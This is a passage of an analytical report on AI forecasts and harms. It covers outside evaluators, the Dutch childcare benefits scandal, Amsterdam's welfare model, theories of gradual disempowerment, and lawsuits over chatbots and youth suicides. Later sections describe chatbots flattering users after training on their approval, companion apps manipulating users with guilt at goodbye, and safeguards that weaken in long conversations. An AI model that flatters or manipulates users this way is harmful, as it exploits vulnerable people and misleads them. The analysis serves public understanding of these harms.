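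Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated the speed of invention, the first of their four stages. Their argument about the later stages is intact, and the first half of the forecast, about jobs, has held so far. Their theory roughly predicts a world in which AI proves major theorems while most people go to work as before.

The missed forecast fits the *AI 2027* scenario better, but Kokotajlo's team signed it too. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. At least for research, these later dates seem to have been an overcorrection, and the team has since moved its forecasts earlier again. However, the proofs don't confirm the feedback loop in the scenario, because a model can check a proof within minutes, while testing an idea for a better model requires an experiment on scarce computers.

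There is now also some evidence against the first forecast, that AI will be normal until strong AGI. The six wrote that before then AI would mostly be a tool and could not work by itself for long periods. Anthropic now describes Fable 5.2 as able to run loosely defined engineering work for days while directing hundreds of other agents. The six also expected research to speed up, "but not dramatically so", and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled is close to the most that this wording allows. Kokotajlo's team had allowed for this in a footnote, where they wrote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

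How gradually AI is spreading depends on what one counts. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that in 2021 he had, if anything, slightly underestimated the speed. He had expected that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots, with no effect on economic growth. He thinks the number of people is already in the billions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, since they count changes in how people work rather than the number of users.

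### The agreed policies and the outside evaluators

The six want developers of the most advanced models to be required to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine the models during training and at its end. Two companies took steps towards this in autumn 2026. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

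An evaluator inside the company can see unreleased models and ask staff about them, which an auditor who tests only the finished product can't do. But the arrangements are voluntary, and each company chooses its own evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or redact their findings. It also matters a great deal how narrow the redactions turn out to be, given how much Anthropic cut from METR's report on its research speed.

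These agreements do not protect employees who report dangers or independent researchers who test models without permission. The six want protection for both groups, but the law has done more for employees. In September 2025, California passed an act that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

METR's report is an encouraging precedent for avoiding a secret intelligence explosion. The six wanted the public to learn of rapid gains quickly, and people outside Anthropic did learn of the acceleration within months, but only because the company gave evaluators access.

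The evaluators' agreements have little bearing on the rule that AI must not control critical systems. The six apply it to nuclear weapons and government decisions, but also to data centres and technology companies. OpenAI's agents already succeed at most of their tasks in monitoring training runs. Monitoring isn't control, but the six did not explain where one becomes the other. A company that delegates a little more each month may break the rule without noticing.

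### Harms the statement leaves out

None of the eleven points deals with discrimination, surveillance, the working conditions of people who label data for AI, or the market power of AI companies. For example, an employer might sort job applications with a small, five-year-old model that ranks women lower. No auditor would examine the model, because it isn't at the frontier, and the software wouldn't have autonomous control, because a manager makes the final choice. The tenth point, which calls the spread of AI "generally good", would even seem to favor the purchase. The advice to treat every system as possibly misaligned might apply, if biased ranking counts as misalignment, but the research that the six recommend would do little for the rejected applicants.

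Some of the policies could help such people indirectly. Protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers would help someone who discovered the bias, if it covered ordinary employers as well as AI companies. Transparency about safety measures would help less, and it would not reduce market power, since a company can publish every test it runs and still own most of the computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor clearly care about present harm. Their earlier project, *AI Snake Oil*, was about dubious and harmful uses of AI "here and now", and included an article on whether an algorithm for matching liver transplants shuts out younger patients. They left such cases out of the joint statement, whose purpose was to compare predictions about AI progress. Nothing in the statement indicates what Kokotajlo's team thinks about these cases, so it provides almost no evidence that the two groups agree on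 present harm.

The statement would be even weaker evidence about capability-focused and sociotechnical writers in general. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the sociotechnical writers who accept rapid gains in capability. Bender and Gebru would probably have refused to sign the forecast about benchmarks, and the AI Now Institute might have asked why the policies don't address who owns AI. The signatories also gave up little by endorsing the shared policies. A proposal to ban police from using face recognition, or to break up a large AI company, would have been a much harder test of their agreement.

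### The promised metrics

The six ended by calling for metrics that could distinguish their two futures in advance, and said they were already working on some together. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, which runs to August 2026, doesn't identify anything as the result of that work. It does include CRUX, a project with many contributors that started in April and evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. The Princeton group also plans a regular index of agent reliability. Either could help, but both would mostly measure what AI can do, and the two sides' short-term forecasts of that barely differ.

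A better way to tell the two futures apart would probably be to measure how long organisations wait, after a model succeeds on tests of a task, before letting it do that task unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this delay to remain long even as models improve, while Kokotajlo's team expects it to shrink, first inside the AI companies. OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents complete unaided could supply part of the comparison if the company keeps publishing them, but someone would have to collect similar figures in hospitals and law firms.

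## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority falsely accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay the money, often tens of thousands of euros at once. Some families lost their homes, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the scandal. The case has become a standard example of the kind of present harm that the forecasters' joint statement left out, because the authority used a risk model to help choose which parents to investigate, though it is easy to blame the model too much.

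### How a €100 mistake became a debt of €11,520

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a scheme, begun in 2005, under which the state covers part of a family's childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96 percent for the poorest. The state pays in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so even an honest family may have to return some of the money.

In 2013, after the government had adopted a tougher line on fraud, the tax authority began scoring applications and renewals with a "risk classification model", which estimated how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores.

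When an application scored high, the authority suspended the family's payments and passed the file to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score. The civil servant asked the parents for more evidence, but the authority often refused to tell them which document was missing or wrong. Civil servants could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small, and had an incentive to do so because the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

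The repayment rule then turned small mistakes into large debts. Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays 96 percent, or €11,520, and the parents pay only €380 of the remaining €480. Under a proportionate rule, the tax authority might reclaim €96, the state's share of the missing €100. Instead, it reclaimed the full €11,520, 120 times as much. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. A high-earning family with the same bill would have received only about €4,000, so poorer families faced larger debts and had less money to repay them.

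If a parent with the fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, the authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. The parent could then no longer pay in instalments, so the family in the example would have had to pay the full €11,520 immediately.

Parents who appealed got little help from the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which until October 2019 read the law as requiring full repayment. In DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, called the court's rulings against the parents "of an unprecedented seriousness".

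### What the model contributed

The tax authority used nationality in several ways, which are often merged in retellings. It included a citizenship indicator in the model, used nationality data to look for organised fraud, and kept records of second nationalities that it should have deleted in 2014. It still held these records for 1.4 million people in 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The data protection authority found the processing unlawful and discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. The tax authority also kept a fraud blacklist, and being on it raised a parent's risk score, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

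The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the authority was, on average, up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks and other action (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). That figure includes both parents selected by the model and parents whom officials selected in other ways.

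A rough formula separates the effect of selection from that of the law. If the authority checks a share s of families, finds a fault in a share e of those it checks, and demands an amount D from each of them, the average loss per family is

L = s × e × D

In an invented example, s is 5 percent for families of Dutch descent and 10 percent for families of foreign descent, and e is 20 percent for both. If D is €11,520, the average loss is €115 in the first group and €230 in the second. Selecting both groups at the lower rate would halve the loss for families of foreign descent. A proportionate repayment rule, with D at €96, would reduce the average loss to less than €2 in both groups. Law and administration therefore made the debts ruinously large. The model caused part of the discrimination in who faced them, and discrimination is a harm even when the debt is small.

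The authority could also seriously harm families without the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped while investigating a single childminding agency. Amnesty itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

### Inquiries and compensation up to 2026

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. A later parliamentary inquiry found failures by the government, parliament and the courts, according to BTW Media.

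By the end of 2023, about 69,000 people had applied for compensation, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. They received over €40,000 each on average after a full assessment, according to Rijksoverheid's March 2026 update, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*. About 19,000 had also claimed for further damage, such as the loss of a house or job, and 3,300 had received money for it. The government hopes to make an offer to everyone entitled to this extra compensation by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reported that in September the foundation handling most of the claims was settling about 300 a month and needed to reach 675.

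The number of victims is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims. If NRC's figure is right, the number of victims falls from 43,000 to about 23,000. That would still be a disaster, but the higher total would be a poor measure of what the tax authority did, let alone of what its model did.

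On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one victim. The tax authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother, some of it rightly, and had seized part of her wages. The money related to eight benefit years, the first of which was 2007, six years before the authority adopted the model. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the court called the family an exceptional case, so other children can't simply rely on the ruling.

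### Whether to predict fraud at all

On the sociotechnical reading, the failure lay in the institutions and began with the decision to predict which parents would submit bad applications. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) make the general case against such decisions in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They found 47 real uses, examined the eight they considered most consequential and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each. They conclude that such a system is illegitimate by default and that its developers must show that it does no harm.

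Several of the flaws fit the Dutch model. One is a mismatch between what the developer wants to predict and what the data measure. The authority was looking for fraud, but the model learned from incorrect applications, most of which could have been honest mistakes. Another is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. The authority could have used the same scores to choose which parents to phone and help with the form, and a high score could then have saved a family from debt. A third is that people need a way to contest decisions, which takes time and money and so undoes much of the promised efficiency. Parents could hardly contest a decision when they did not know what they had done wrong.

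Wang and colleagues use the Dutch case on their website to illustrate this last flaw. They write that the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, but the algorithm only selected files, and civil servants made the accusations. The case is also borderline under their definition, because whether an application contains a mistake is partly a fact about the present.

Their alternatives have drawbacks too. They admit that human judgment is noisy, expensive and often biased, but point out that simple formulas an official can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on many tasks. An authority that can't check everyone still has to choose whom to check. Choosing at random would have prevented discrimination in selection and perhaps made the scandal smaller, but it would not have prevented the scandal, because random checks would still have ruined people under the Dutch repayment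 rule.

A capability-focused reader would see a weak system that optimised a bad proxy. A model with a few dozen indicators might not distinguish a missing signature from an invented child. A language model of 2026 could read the contract, detect the missing signature and write to the parents about it in their own language. Used by officials who wanted to help, such a model could have prevented many of the debts.

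But the tax authority wanted to recover money. If a better model had raised the share of checks that found a fault from 20 to 60 percent, parents' average loss would have tripled, assuming the same number of checks and the same rule about what happened after a mistake. More capability would have helped only if the authority had also changed that rule or changed the target from mistakes to fraud. Even with a model that could recognise fraud reliably, officials would still have had to be willing to let off parents who had only made mistakes.

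### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Its designers wanted it to be open and fair, but the project failed, as Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) describe in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, the French version of an investigation for MIT Technology Review.

City staff already checked applications for mistakes and sent doubtful ones to an investigator. According to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that worked on the investigation, Smart Check was meant to replicate that first screening. It used municipal records such as income, assets, addresses and earlier welfare claims to give each application a risk score. A high score led to an investigation but did not by itself mean the applicant had done anything wrong.

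The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* describes the model as an "explainable boosting machine" with 15 inputs, none of them a sensitive characteristic such as nationality. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an official can see why a score is high, which was impossible with the tax authority's system. The city also consulted outsiders, and its entry in the national Algorithm Register lists three assessments, covering data protection, human rights and ethics.

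The first version was nevertheless biased against migrants and men. Leaving out nationality doesn't prevent this, because other inputs can carry much of the same information. The developers corrected the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. A common method gives each combination of group g and result y the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

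where P is the share of cases in the data. Suppose the records cover 100 migrants, 60 of them with a problem, and 100 other applicants, 40 of them with a problem. Migrants with a problem then get a weight of 0.25/0.3, or 0.83, and migrants without one get 0.25/0.2, or 1.25. For the other applicants the weights are the other way round. After weighting, the model sees a problem rate of 50 percent in both groups.

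That correction works if the real rates are equal and the records differ only because staff used to check migrants more closely. If the real rates among new applicants are 50 percent for migrants and 40 percent for the others, the corrected model will overestimate problems among the others and wrongly flag more of them. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, where the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women after the correction. The city tried the model in a pilot, found that it could not treat applicants fairly, and stopped using it in September 2023.

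Amsterdam chose a simple type of model so that people could understand it, and a more capable one might have found more real problems with fewer false flags. But the city had only records of past investigations to train it on, and a more capable model would have learned the habits in them at least as well. It also would not have settled which kind of equality the city should want, the choice at the centre of the dispute over American risk scores. Returning to human screening did not make the process fair either, since the model's first version had learned from records that officials created.

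Amsterdam could stop in time because it had tested its model for bias and flagged cases went to an investigator rather than having payments suspended. The tax authority's model was also biased, but it could cut off a family's income before anyone had looked at the file. This difference supports the sociotechnical reading of the damage in the national scandal. Amsterdam's experience also supports Wang and colleagues' view that good design can't easily remove the flaws, though one failed project can't show that nobody could do better.

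Some of the people affected may not want such a system even if it works. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

National practice has changed less than one might expect after the scandal. The data protection authority wrote in its report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in the government's use of discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens in search of fraud and crime.

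### Two routes from such harms to catastrophe

Writers on human extinction from AI usually treat a case like this as a separate subject, and some critics think that discussing extinction distracts from it. Two theories connect such cases to extinction.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly does irreversible damage, from an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission does very little by itself.

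Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Years of AI-made propaganda, security breaches, mass surveillance, job losses and rights violations have left people poor and distrustful. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash and riots follow. Distrust deepens social divisions and makes order harder to restore. Governments are too busy with crises and broken infrastructure at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The Dutch scandal would count as both a rights violation and a cause of distrust. Kasirzadeh claims that some social harms can combine in ways that researchers miss if they study each one separately, not that every social harm has existential consequences. Her scenario still depends on a very large trigger, and an attack on three continents' power grids would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society.

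In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence without a triggering event or any AI seeking power. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Citizens influence a state by voting, but also because it needs their taxes, work and obedience. Officials can bend a rule that would do something absurd, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI does this work more cheaply, competition pushes states and companies to use it, and the state has less reason to respond to what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers. Losing influence over one system also weakens people's influence over the others, as when companies enriched by AI lobby against limits on it. In the end, people might be unable to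 secure even food.

The Dutch case both supports and complicates this theory. One of the theory's claims is that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will follow those rewards more effectively. The tax authority had such a reward, because it had to pay for its fraud detection with recovered benefits. The complication is that human discretion, which is supposed to keep the state responsive to its citizens, failed while people still held every post. Civil servants reviewed the files and judges heard the appeals, and for years most of them applied the rule. Keeping a person in charge of each decision, a common proposal for controlling AI, is therefore not enough if that person can't see the reasons for a score or has no freedom to be lenient.

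Parents, lawyers, journalists, whistle-blowers and a few members of parliament also ended the scandal, by asking questions until the government fell. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a state run mostly by AI would have fewer insiders to leak documents and less need to listen to the parents.

### Why small harms may not add up

The main objection to both theories is that societies also repair damage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, strikes, political conflict and new laws. They also expect much the same outcome everywhere, although Europe, China and the United States already govern AI very differently. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in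 1811 and 1812. The example is awkward because Jedlička admits that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. History gives good reason to expect resistance, though it is much weaker evidence that resistance will succeed.

A small model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let H be the amount of unrepaired harm in a society, d the new harm each year and c the share of existing harm that the society repairs each year. Then

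H(next year) = H + d − cH

If c stays at 0.2, the harm H stops growing once it reaches d/c, which is 45 with 9 units of new harm a year and 55 with 11. On these assumptions, small harms never add up to a catastrophe.

Now suppose that harm weakens the ability to repair it, for instance because people stop trusting courts and newspapers, so that c = 0.2 − 0.001H. The society can then repair at most 10 units of harm a year, when H is 100. With 9 units of new harm a year, H still levels off at about 68, but with 11 it keeps rising and c eventually falls to zero. The same modest increase that was harmless before now leads to collapse. The arguments of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit's team require real societies to behave something like the second version, while Jedlička's objection fits the first.

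Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. That is a fair point about how fast damage spreads, but the same connections spread vaccines and aid, and people recovered from the pandemic.

The Dutch case shows that repair works, but very slowly. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government aims to finish making compensation offers by the end of 2027. That is about ten years after the warnings, in a rich country with a free press and independent courts, and the repair appears to have sent a great deal of money to the wrong people. We can't tell from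 one country whether c falls as harm grows. Researchers could learn more by measuring the time from first warning to remedy in many such scandals, and checking whether it gets longer as governments replace officials with AI.

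## Chatbots and vulnerable young users

In the Dutch scandal, officials stood between the model and the families. A chatbot deals with its user directly, sometimes for hours a day. Families have sued two companies, Character.AI and OpenAI, over the deaths of young people who had confided in their chatbots. People who fear superintelligence and people who campaign for consumer protection both cite these deaths as a warning, which makes this the clearest case of a concern that the two approaches share. But courts have established much less than the families allege. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988.)

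### The case against Character.AI

Character.AI's users talk to invented characters, many of them based on celebrities or fictional figures. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. Her complaint says that he fell in love with a character from a television series and withdrew to his bedroom. It also says that he saw a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia also objects to the app's design. The characters imitated nervous stammering and often insisted that they were real people, and some were labeled "therapist". The app did not confirm users' ages, and until August 2024 its rating allowed children of 12.

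Character.AI and Google both asked the court to dismiss the suit. Google had rehired Character.AI's founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. A judge at that stage must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order contains no finding about what caused the boy's death.

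The order takes provisional positions on the law. The companies argued that the constitutional right to free speech covers a chatbot's output, because users have a right to receive it. Judge Anne Conway replied that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output is speech. She treated the app as a product, whose maker can be liable for defects, for claims about its design, such as the missing age checks. She did not extend this to claims about the ideas in the conversations. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the company had released something with foreseeable risks that it could control.

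The order quotes the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which warns that people read too much meaning into fluent text. According to the complaint, Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, and its employees had also raised this concern.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge got much of this wrong. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss a defect in such an app without discussing its output. The second objection is strong for a feature like flattery, which is both design and content, but weaker for age checks, which a company can add without changing any conversation. Goldman also thought the Constitution rules out mandatory age checks, but five weeks after the order the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

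Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle the case before a jury heard it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. ABC 17 News reported that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same year, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

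### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it later encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company said Raine broke its terms of use, had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, and told ChatGPT that people around him had ignored his requests for help. The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either account.

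A San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in early 2026. Eight appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. By 1 December the number of coordinated cases had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

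One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations. They say he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT for nearly three years, for things like homework and hiking routes. In January he began asking it about Stoic philosophy, and they allege that it drew him towards nihilism even though it had information about his age. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them.

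States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite the models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

The rulings so far have been about procedure. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that a federal judge in April let a suit over an adult's death continue alongside a related one in a state court. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that if a court agrees, this could decide the product liability claims, because product liability law covers only products. KQED's *Families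 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported in December that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It comes partly from training, in which developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

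In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in May that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small example shows how a modest change can tip the balance. Let M be the score that the main reward gives an answer, U the score from users' ratings, and w the weight on users' ratings. The total reward is

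R = (1 − w)M + wU

In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on M and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on M and 0.9 on U. Their combined scores are 0.8 − 0.3w for the honest answer and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one. The honest answer scores higher when w is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has asked for it.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users' approval had therefore misled OpenAI both in training the model and in deciding to release it. In the terms of Weidinger's team, OpenAI had tested capability carefully but had learned too little about how people interact with the model.

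Safeguards are more likely to fail in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of ChatGPT's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. The company said ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis line's number when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. Even without this decline, a safeguard that works 99.9 percent of the time on each message has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 messages (1 − 0.999^1000).

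Memory and personas make users more attached to chatbots. A chatbot that remembers a user's fears can bring them up again in later conversations, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Character.AI's chatbots also had personas with names, manners and declared feelings, so ending a conversation could feel like leaving a person.

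Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the Guardian in September 2025 that Raine's case was an early form of the problem he fears. OpenAI had not wanted its model to behave as the family alleges, and he expects the same gap between intention and behaviour to be catastrophic in much smarter systems. The April update supports his point that models can behave in ways their developers did not intend, since a leading company accidentally trained in a trait and noticed only after release. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because OpenAI could withdraw the model. Alignment remains unsolved, as the six forecasters agreed, but this failure had a fairly ordinary cause.

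### What companies gain from attachment

For a sociotechnical reader, the reward formula is only part of the explanation, because somebody chose to reward approval and companies want users to come back. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps. The chatbots responded manipulatively to more than a third of them, for example by appealing to guilt. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. One wellbeing app in the sample never used them, so a company can do without them.

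Chatbot companies cannot turn users' time into profit as easily as social networks can, however. Every reply uses computing power, so a free user who talks for two hours a day is an expense unless the company earns something in return. Character.AI sold a subscription for $9.99 a month. It also used people's chats, including health disclosures, for "monetization" and training, according to a notice from 40 attorneys general quoted in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it a stronger reason to keep people talking.

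Age checks were weak because users could enter a false date of birth. American law also gave companies little reason to do more, because people generally have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Judge Conway found another basis for a duty, but a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said in Context's *Chatbots pose challenge to guarding child mental health* that injured users and bereaved parents bear the costs of these apps, and that he hoped damages would push companies towards safer designs. If, for example, an age check costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million worth of harm, a company that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm would save $5 million in damages, so it has no financial reason to install the check. If courts made it pay for half,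 it would save $25 million, which is more than the check costs.

### The bankruptcy and the users' chats

Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI staff. TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026) reports that Disney had hired Character.AI's former chief executive and wanted to license the company's technology, a year after sending it a cease-and-desist letter for using Disney characters.

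The app itself, with its users' conversations, went to auction separately. In November, 42 attorneys general objected. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats deal with self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The company had promised not to sell such data, and the states pointed out that nothing in the agreement would stop the buyer from reselling it, according to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI*. They asked the court to at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character.AI chose it. A judge still approved it as lead bidder, according to KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling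 private conversations* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* values its bid at $32 million in total, and Disney will pay $20 million for its licence. A judge must still approve the sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), Character.AI says that the data will move with the platform so that adults can keep their characters and histories, but that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

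That is a real concession to the states, but it depends on knowing who is under 18. The 2.1 million figure counts people who gave an age below 18. The company also estimated ages from behaviour, which should identify some of the children who lied about their age. The chats of those it missed would go to the buyer as adults' chats.

The bankruptcy also shows a limit to Bergman's strategy. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which would have to cover everything the company owes. The prospect of a larger judgment can't deter a company that could never pay it. This is one reason it mattered that Conway kept Google in Garcia's case, on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product.

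### Counting people in distress

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

The number indicates how often people in distress turn to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT made them worse. About 1.4 percent of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, according to a national survey. Suppose, for illustration, that planning lasted between five and six weeks on average. Then about 0.15 percent of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, with or without chatbots. That matches the share for ChatGPT, but the comparison is weak because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many people would never tell a chatbot. Even a sound match could hide harm by ChatGPT. If it had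 caused the crisis for one in a hundred of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people, but the share would differ by less than 0.002 percentage points. OpenAI also gave no separate figure for minors.

### Trials of benefit and harm

Controlled trials can provide better evidence about cause. The most encouraging one tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety, clearly more than among people on the waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, while a teenager alone with a commercial app has no such supervision. People on a waiting list also know they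 are not being treated, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is.

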